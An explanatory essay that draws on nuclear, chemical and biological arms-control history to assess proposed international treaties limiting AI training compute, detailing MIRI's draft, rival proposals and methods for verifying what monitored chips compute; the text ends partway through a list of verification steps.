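Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 50 kg, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,990 kg. It should have 60 kg left. If it has 52 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, which may be enough for a bomb. But an error of half a percent in measuring the receipts would come to 40 kg. Accounting alone therefore cannot show whether plutonium has been diverted from a large plant, so the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and short-notice inspections.

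Inspectors can check a sample instead of measuring everything. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium each, so a state would have to empty ten cans to obtain 8 kg. Inspectors who open 20 cans at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives 90% as its "high" detection probability and 20% as its "low" one. Opening three cans would be enough to reach the low one. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

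How much has to go missing before it matters? The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. How often inspectors have to come depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
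|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The last column lists the timeliness goals from the 2001 glossary, which the agency may relax for states that have earned its confidence. One weakness is that a state with plutonium metal could have its bomb parts ready within ten days, while inspectors aim to notice within a month. However, the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs in secret.

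If inspectors find broken seals, are denied access or cannot account for enough nuclear material to make a bomb, the IAEA's Board of Governors can refer the case to the UN Security Council, but the council may not act. In the early 1990s the agency's measurements contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

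### How Iraq changed the inspections

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and before 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites and found the material there in order, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium. After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme and gave inspectors far wider rights to search. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Some of the secret work had taken place at Iraq's main declared site, in buildings that the earlier inspections had not covered.

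The inspectors had mostly checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct and had no good way to tell whether they were complete. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform, Programme 93+2, to close this gap. Some measures needed new legal powers, which the agency set out in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts such a protocol reports on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The agency also examines each country as a whole, working out every plausible route to a bomb and looking for signs of each.

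States can refuse the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader powers. According to the American Nuclear Society, it was in force in 136 states by about 2021, or just over two thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The agency got these powers only after its embarrassing failure to detect Iraq's undeclared nuclear work, and writing them down took another six years. A treaty on AI chips that covered only declared data centres would start with the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

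### Biological weapons, with no inspections

President Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them, came into force in 1975. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, and it broke the convention from the start. It ran much of its weapons programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed as long as the convention, according to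 *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. A former deputy head of Biopreparat defected the same year. *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, lists questions that were still open years later, including what had happened to the seed cultures that the Soviet Union planned to use to grow weapons in wartime.

Negotiators later drafted an inspection protocol, but the United States withdrew its support in 2001. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* attributes this partly to a US belief that the protocol would create a false impression that an international body could verify compliance. Verification is difficult because a laboratory needs much the same equipment to make vaccines as to make weapons, and it can grow a new stock from a small sample. AI models present similar difficulties, since a model can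 serve both peaceful and harmful purposes and anyone with the file can copy it.

### Chemical weapons, with inspections of private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires member states to declare and destroy their stocks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the destruction, which ended in July 2023 when the United States eliminated the last declared stock.

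The OPCW also inspects private chemical companies, which makes it a closer precedent for AI than the early nuclear agreements. The convention groups chemicals by danger and usefulness and sets quantity thresholds for each group. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes nerve agents, and only for purposes such as research and protection. For chemicals that industry makes in bulk, a plant must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and is subject to inspection above 200 tonnes. Most of the industry therefore avoids intrusive checks.

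Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice of any site it finds suspicious in another member state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no member has ever done so. Syria gave other members grounds for suspicion. It joined in 2013 and declared its stocks, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. A government that demands a challenge inspection risks a diplomatic quarrel and, if inspectors find nothing, embarrassment.

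### American and Russian missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, which was still allowed to make a long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. The Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gate to tell the two apart without opening everything that left. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

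A separate series of treaties limited long-range weapons, beginning with START in 1991. The last, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, and the two governments exchanged updated lists twice a year. During an inspection, the inspectors chose a missile and the host country removed its nose cone. Covers let the inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design, which was a practical answer to the conflict between transparency and security.

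On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, by October the United States and Russia had no formal or tacit limits and were not negotiating.

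Russia had offered to keep the limits on warheads for another year if the United States did the same, but Moscow said it received no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Washington does not want to limit its arsenal while China expands its own, and insists that China join any new agreement. Moscow wants British and French weapons to count too. Trump said on 19 October that he was ready to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi. Two countries with roughly equal arsenals were able to bargain over limits, but a third country's growth made those limits unattractive to one of them. A limit on AI that bound only the United States and China could have the same problem if another country caught up.

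### Is a chip like a kilogram of plutonium?

The nuclear system has attracted the most interest from people who want to control AI. It regulates a scarce physical input to a dangerous technology with many peaceful uses, as a treaty on chips would. The resemblance is closer in some respects than in others:

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Countability | Inspectors weigh it, with some error | Inspectors can count individual chips |
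| Civilian use | Power stations, research and medicine, at licensed sites | Ordinary business throughout the economy |
| Ownership | Governments ran the industry in its first decades | Private companies own most of the chips and lead development |
| Speed of change | The significant quantities were the same in 2001 and 2022 | Better chips and algorithms keep changing what a given number of chips can do |
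| Final product | Bombs require special plants and leave physical traces | A model is a file that its owner can copy |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they stay in one piece. Measurement error can make some plutonium appear to be missing, but chips don't have this problem. The sampling method that works for sealed cans would also work for racks of chips.

A chip is more like a reactor than like plutonium, because it can make either a permitted product or a forbidden one. Inspectors can check what a reactor has made by measuring the composition of the fuel that comes out of it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA's authority rests on such physical evidence, and that an "IAEA for AI" would lack it unless somebody found a substitute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI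 Risks* (2026) both find that methods for looking inside neural networks cannot yet provide one. These objections do not rule out counting chips, but they do apply to establishing what the chips have computed. Proposals for doing that rely more on instruments and cryptography than on human inspectors.

Rapid progress in AI makes it hard to choose an equivalent of the significant quantity used for nuclear material. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as today, but a compute threshold goes out of date. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over three years to cover equally capable models.

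Inspections would have to be frequent as well. The IAEA bases its detection goals on how long a state needs to turn material into a weapon. Since ten thousand H100s need less than twelve days for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, monthly visits might find only a finished model. A treaty could slow such training by banning unmonitored clusters of that size, but the nuclear inspection timetable could not be used unchanged.

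The more civilian use a technology has, the more disruption a limit on it would cause. In the 1940s governments could consider handing the whole atomic industry to the UN because it was small and its commercial value was uncertain. AI is already an important industry, with owners who will defend it. But its civilian value also gives governments something to trade. States accepted IAEA inspections partly in exchange for civilian nuclear technology, and access to chips or cloud computing might serve the same purpose.

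Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference that affects whether a limit could last. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, so a government would give up more by accepting a cap. The danger of AI is also harder to picture. People had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before negotiations began in 1946, while AI accidents may seem far-fetched until a serious one happens.

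### What researchers take from these cases

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the Baruch Plan that governments can take radical proposals seriously when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. In 1946 the United States officially proposed to give up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. But much of the support was shallow. Some officials backed international control only as long as it required no sacrifice from their own side, and public opinion shifted with each spy scandal.

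The negotiations over the Baruch Plan also show how politicians can waste a chance to control nuclear weapons internationally. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and Baruch rewrote a plan that experts had drafted, partly out of vanity. He then fought hardest over the veto, which hardly mattered, since any state could act as it saw fit if the treaty collapsed. But Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. The United States and the Soviet Union would have needed, for example, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia or more equal military power. Talks also carried risks for the governments involved, which could reveal secrets, offend allies or slow their own programmes for nothing.

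Papers on the IAEA tend to be more optimistic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the agency's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and later grew into today's intrusive system. A similar agency for AI could start small and expand as states came to trust it. The paper also cites assessments that the IAEA has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and watching for violations, in response to critics who call it a failure. But the agency's growth took decades, and there may not be that much time for AI.

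Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses how feasible 24 of the IAEA's tools would be for AI, leaving aside whether AI needs such an agency. She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's own database collects news, scientific papers and commercial announcements twice a day, and independent researchers could build an equivalent for AI without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible, and a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the step closest to nuclear accounting, as low in feasibility. The obstacle to the inventory is political, because no international body has the power to demand one. The tools available now are therefore the ones a dishonest government could most easily evade, though the IAEA gets much of its strength from comparing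 different kinds of evidence.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical agreements as the strongest precedents because both combine legal duties with technical inspections and a standing organisation. Ansari quotes the researcher Mauricio Baker, who argues more specifically that, with certain preparations, states could reduce the problems of verifying AI to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Those preparations have to come before the treaty. Ansari also reports that the analyst Michael Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect model for AI among them. Which one fits best depends on which danger turns out to be real. Where strict verification proves impossible, some researchers reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) would fall back on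 norms, openness and contact between experts. The Soviet biological programme shows the risk of relying on norms alone when a state expects a military advantage from cheating.

### The treaties that nobody signed

Governments sign arms agreements when they think they can check compliance without unacceptable drawbacks, so the treaties in the history books cover easier cases than average. Suppose states face ten dangerous technologies and find a workable way to monitor three of them. They sign three treaties, and two succeed. Someone who studies only the treaties will find a success rate of two thirds, but the chance of success for a technology chosen at random from the ten was one in five. If Coe and Vaynman are right about why arms control is rare, it has failed much more often because states never signed a treaty than because they broke one.

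Some treaties also ban weapons that their members had largely stopped wanting. The United States had abandoned its biological weapons before the convention existed, and by the 1990s the great powers had little military use for poison gas. Of the agreements described here, only the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the NPT are still in force, and the NPT lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their nuclear weapons. The Washington treaty, the INF Treaty and New START, which have all ended, required the strongest states to limit or give up weapons they valued highly. A limit on AGI would likewise require the strongest states to restrict something they value highly.

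Selection can also make the record look worse than it is. Governments tend to seek treaties for the weapons they fear most, which are often the hardest to give up, and an agreement that ends may already have achieved its purpose. The INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles from Europe for three decades. Zaidi and Dafoe advise putting less weight on how the Baruch Plan ended, since one shock might have changed the result, and more on how the people involved formed their beliefs and made their decisions. Applying this advice to the other cases makes the record more useful for designing inspections than for estimating how likely states are to agree to them.

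## What would a treaty on computing hardware require?

A treaty on AI chips would need the same parts as an arms control agreement: numerical limits, a list of what each state holds, an organization to run it, and rules for changing or leaving it. One of the most complete drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They describe many of their numbers as guesses that need further study.

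The draft treaty prohibits superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could test a half-trained model for this ability, so the parties would presume that anyone who trains an AI above the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limits are meant to stop progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

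The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to join, partly because members would rarely sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most advanced chips but is not a party to treaties such as the NPT. But it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and a chip treaty could copy this arrangement.

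### How large a training run may be

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

For a training run in the monitored band, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and estimate the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector on site would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list, and the treaty's technical staff could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

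The ban on training starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would stop a developer from training a similar model from scratch. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms will have made a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive by the time a treaty takes effect. Owners could go on running existing models, including the between 50 and 100 that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

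Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit compute, which is only a proxy for danger. The thresholds will therefore forbid some harmless models and permit some dangerous ones. The technical staff could exempt harmless models in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. They could also test any model trained under the treaty and propose lower thresholds if they find dangerous ones. But these tests would come after training, when the developer already has the weights.

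Developers can also improve a finished model by training it further, so the draft separately limits such training to 10²³ FLOP. This limit applies to any training of a model that predates the treaty, so nobody could use an old model as the starting point for a large new run.

The draft treaty does not cap the compute used to run a finished model, although many models do better when they can work on a problem for longer. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The draft depends on this judgement, which gets weaker with every new generation of models. Once a model can do most of the work of an AI researcher, a ban on new training would leave the most useful research tool in operation. Governments would then have to monitor inference too, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more intrusive.

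### Why a limit on runs needs a limit on clusters

On paper, an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. In training it might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones, or about 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The length of a training run is then

time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
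|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,600 | 4 hours | 2 days | 18 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

A treaty would need to limit both the size of training runs and the size of unmonitored clusters. If it limited only training runs, a company with 10,000 unmonitored chips could break the limit in three days and have the weights before an inspector arrived. If it limited only unmonitored clusters, the owner of a monitored data centre could train whatever it liked while inspectors watched. With both limits, inspectors would monitor every cluster that could break the 10²⁴ limit quickly, and the clusters they didn't monitor would need years to break it.

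Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents. Anything larger is a "covered chip cluster". Three servers with eight H100s each, for example, would count as one if they were in the same building. The unit measures computing speed, so owners of faster chips may keep fewer of them unmonitored. In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, which is more than almost any hobbyist would spend.

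Chips in different places also count together if they work on the same task or if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Without this rule, a developer could spread 1,600 chips over a hundred small sites and, with good enough connections, finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days.

The 16-chip limit works less well for further training. A group with 16 unmonitored H100s could take a published model and, in six months, use more than the 10²³ FLOP allowed for further training. Scher and colleagues also consider a faster case, with 8-bit numbers and chips working at half their top speed, in which 16 chips need two years for 10²⁴ FLOP and therefore about 73 days for 10²³. The draft allows the technical staff to lower the chip limit, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents, but that would only double these times. Governments would have to rely on informants and intelligence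 services to catch a small, patient group.

### Registering old chips and following new ones

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every covered cluster on its territory and place it in a monitored facility. It would give the technical staff a register of the chips' types, locations, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as broken and hide them.

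Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is if inspectors could secure and monitor it. A university with a few dozen chips might have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Permitted work would include running existing models, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues do not want to destroy the chips. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

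The deadline is tight because governments could find the biggest data centres within days or weeks, but might have to build new facilities before they could move thousands of smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues therefore describe a staged alternative. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days to comply, owners of more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller owners would follow. This would give inspectors more time to prepare, but it would also give anyone who wanted to hide chips more time to do so.

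Monitors would follow new AI chips through the manufacture of the processor and its memory, testing, packaging, sale and installation. A factory that did not allow this would have to stop making AI chips. The council that governs the treaty could also cap yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling enough chips to develop superintelligence quickly.

The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter than those for chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but every council member would have to approve a sale of machines. This is because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a country that equipped its factories and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer.

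### Who decides, and how a state leaves

The council would at first consist of the United States and China. It would set policy and appoint the director of the technical body, which would keep the registers, review training runs and propose new thresholds. In an emergency the director could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

China and the United States would both have to agree to every council decision, so neither could outvote the other. But the council has to approve any challenge inspection, so the treaty as written would let either country block a search on its own soil. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort with full access to the technical body's information. That would help a government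 reach its own conclusion, but it wouldn't give inspectors access to a site.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI's leaders published to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a related draft with a different governing structure. Its council has the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could order an inspection even if the United States or China objected. The agency would also keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas Scher and colleagues would pass it to both governments. Keeping this information secret is safer if the race models are right. But the two leading powers may well refuse to join a body that can outvote them, and a treaty without them would achieve little.

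Countries outside the council would have little say under the draft by Scher and colleagues. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. But an amendment would bind every country in the treaty as soon as the council members agreed on it, and a country that disliked the new rules could only leave.

To leave the draft treaty, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and no such surrender. A government that leaves to build superintelligence is very unlikely to give up its chips first, and with 10,000 chips it could complete a forbidden training run in three days. A year's notice is therefore useful only if other states can still stop the chips from working. Scher and colleagues mention ways to do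 this, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that need regular permission from several countries. They left these out of the draft to keep it simpler.

The treaty has no end date. Governments might lift the limits once researchers have shown over several years that they can solve problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

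### Should a treaty restrict research?

As algorithms improve, the limit on clusters would go out of date along with the limit on runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same level of protection would require lowering the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. A typical home computer has a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity, so the limit would reach home computers a year or two later. Governments would then have to choose between monitoring private computers and letting the treaty fail.

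The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to train outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The technical body would divide this research into work that may continue under supervision and work that nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

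They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, with good reason. The boundary is vague, because a method that helps a medical model learn from fewer scans may also help a general model learn from less text, and the researcher may not know this until the experiment is over. The restrictions could also block some safety research. Governments would lift the treaty's limits only after progress in alignment, which may require new ways of training general models.

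A ban on efficient chips would also have drawbacks outside AI safety, since these chips save electricity. Scher and colleagues include these chips in the ban because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide.

It is uncertain whether governments could enforce a research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. A government could interview that many people and keep track of where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A few researchers using ordinary computers and an approach that needs little compute might escape notice. A ban would mainly slow large organisations that want to obey the law, which have made most of the progress so far.

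Governments have restricted knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. When a magazine planned to publish the secret of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government took it to court, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates freedom of speech. There are also gentler methods, such as the international centre that paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research after the Cold War, and the 1975 agreement among biologists to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

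A government that tracks researchers and knows the location of every large computer could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be worse. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that anyone could control it, will give this reply less weight.

Whether a halt requires restrictions on research depends on how long it lasts. For a two-year pause, governments could avoid a research ban by lowering the limit for unmonitored clusters to about two H100s. This would inconvenience many laboratories but leave people free to think and publish. Over decades, lowering the limit could not keep up with the historical rate of progress, so a long halt would need either restrictions on research or a great deal of luck.

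### What other designs leave legal

The effect of a compute limit depends heavily on its wording, as an earlier draft treaty shows. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and a "danger threshold" of 10²¹. States would have to regulate systems between the two, for instance with security rules and independent audits. But the ban above 10²⁴ covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year. The text also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. A developer that trained with 16-bit numbers, as many do, could have argued that its operations did not count. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

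Miotti's treaty would be easier to sign than MIRI's draft, but also easier to evade. It would not restrict research or require anyone to move chips. Governments would report their large concentrations of hardware and negotiate later about an agency to check the reports. States would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. The treaty would take effect once two states ratified it, and a state could leave after six months.

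In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap on training of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the MIRI limit. He also proposes a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a system, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. This second cap partly answers the objection that inference adds ability. The United States would begin by asking companies to stop runs above the cap, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. An international agreement and agency would come later.

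| | Banned | Allowed under conditions | Free of special duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | New runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, further training above 10²³, some research | Runs above 10²², use of large clusters for existing models | Smaller runs on small clusters |
| Miotti | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any AGI | Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ | Systems below 10²¹ |
| Keep the Future Human | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP or inference above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | AGI below the caps, with an approved safety plan | Systems weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence |

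Aguirre also counts compute differently. Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability with little compute. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one took 10²³, Scher and colleagues would count 10²³ for the small one, although their inspectors would see the training data and could refuse the run. Aguirre would add the two together. His method accounts better for the source of the small model's ability, but it requires records of where all the training data came from, and these records may not exist for text collected from the internet.

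Below the caps, the proposal relies on licensing and the courts. The makers of a highly capable, general and autonomous system would be liable for any harm it caused, even without proof of carelessness. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability could apply instead if the system was weak, narrow or unable to act much on its own, if experts had shown it to be safe, or if it used at most a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps. This gives companies a reason to choose safer designs, but a court can award damages only if a claimant and a defendant still exist after the harm.

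Two other proposals focus more on the supply of chips. One, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into the chips with tracking, licences and caps on production. Work within a chip's limits would remain legal, and governments could tighten the limits if they saw danger. This plan depends more on tamper-proof hardware than the MIRI draft does.

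Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes four institutions that would allow frontier training to continue: national regulators, an international agency that certifies them, an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries with certified rules, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies to carry out the largest training runs. The United States may prefer this to a halt on training. But China could see the partnership as a rival's AGI project, and would have little reason to help enforce the rest of the plan.

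### Treaties that wait for a warning sign

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they repeated this in the 2026 conference version. The treaty would mean giving up benefits from better AI, ending the American lead, and costing companies and investors money. But MIRI's *Summary* says that support for a policy can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. It describes a gradual route in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI in cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and only later test inspections and negotiate limits.

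Governments could prepare for such a change of mind by signing a conditional treaty. They would agree on the limits now but apply them only when a particular warning sign appeared, such as a model that can do most of an AI company's research. A government that considers the danger remote would expect to give up little by signing, because it would expect the limits never to apply. Negotiating in advance would also save time later, since the negotiations for the START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years, on and off.

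MIRI's researchers oppose waiting because, they argue, nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They say governments must halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control every copy. *If Anyone Builds It* considers smaller steps that would keep a halt possible, but does not recommend them, because the danger may not become clearer before it is too late. A warning sign would therefore have to appear well before the danger, and nobody has shown that such a sign exists.

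The parties would also have to agree that the sign had appeared. If both the United States and China had to confirm it, the country that was ahead could deny the evidence and keep going. If either could start the halt alone, the country that was behind could start it on weak evidence, since it would lose less by stopping. Independent experts might be able to decide whether the sign had appeared, using a test fixed in advance, but companies would have to give them access to their newest models.

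A conditional treaty would have to put the registers and inspections in place from the start and postpone only the limits on training until the sign appears. If governments began to register chips only then, and took the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow, a group with 10,000 H100s could complete about forty runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the meantime. As a useful precaution, Miotti also suggests that each state regularly practise stopping a training run.

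## How could inspectors tell what monitored chips are doing?

Once inspectors have counted the chips in a declared data centre, they still have to find out what the chips compute. From the outside, a rack of H100s that answers customers' questions looks the same as one that trains a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, divides the problem into four checks. The owner first declares which code, data and models the chips ran. Inspectors then have to establish that

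- the declaration is true, so the declared code and data really produced the declared model;
- the declared work followed the rules, for instance because the model passed a required safety test;
- the declared chips did no other large job;
- the country has no large stock of undeclared chips, which requires a search outside the monitored facilities.

A developer that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of undeclared jobs, the developer would leave the forbidden job out of its declaration, and inspectors would have a 20% chance of catching it.

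Baker and his colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found six ways, or "layers", of gathering evidence. Each could in principle cover all four checks:

| Layer | What it observes | What it depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Code and data on each chip | Chips that run only approved system software | The owner exploits a flaw in the hardware |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices that both sides have examined | The taps see too little, or nobody can interpret the data |
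| Physical sensors, plus reruns of declared work | Power use, temperature and similar signals | Trusted computers to analyse the readings | A forbidden job fits within the measurement error |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Safe contact with inspectors | The few people involved stay loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Access to the right people | Employees lie convincingly |
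| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, hacked computers | Capable spy agencies | The other side keeps its secrets, or third countries doubt the evidence |

Two layers that each catch 70% of violations would together catch 91% if they failed independently. The layers may not fail independently, because a government that controls the chip designer, the data centre and the staff could attack several at once.

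### Checking a declared training run

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed that developers could prove they had trained a model by keeping records that someone else could partly repeat. Two years later, Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for enforcing rules on large training runs. With later additions, the procedure works roughly like this:

1. The developer fixes the training code, the data and the model's random starting weights, and gives the inspectors a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
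2. During training, software on the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and stores its hash or sends it to a server the inspectors trust.
3. After training, the developer puts the code, data and snapshots on a computer that both sides trust. The inspectors check them against the hashes, including hashes taken from a random sample of the chips.
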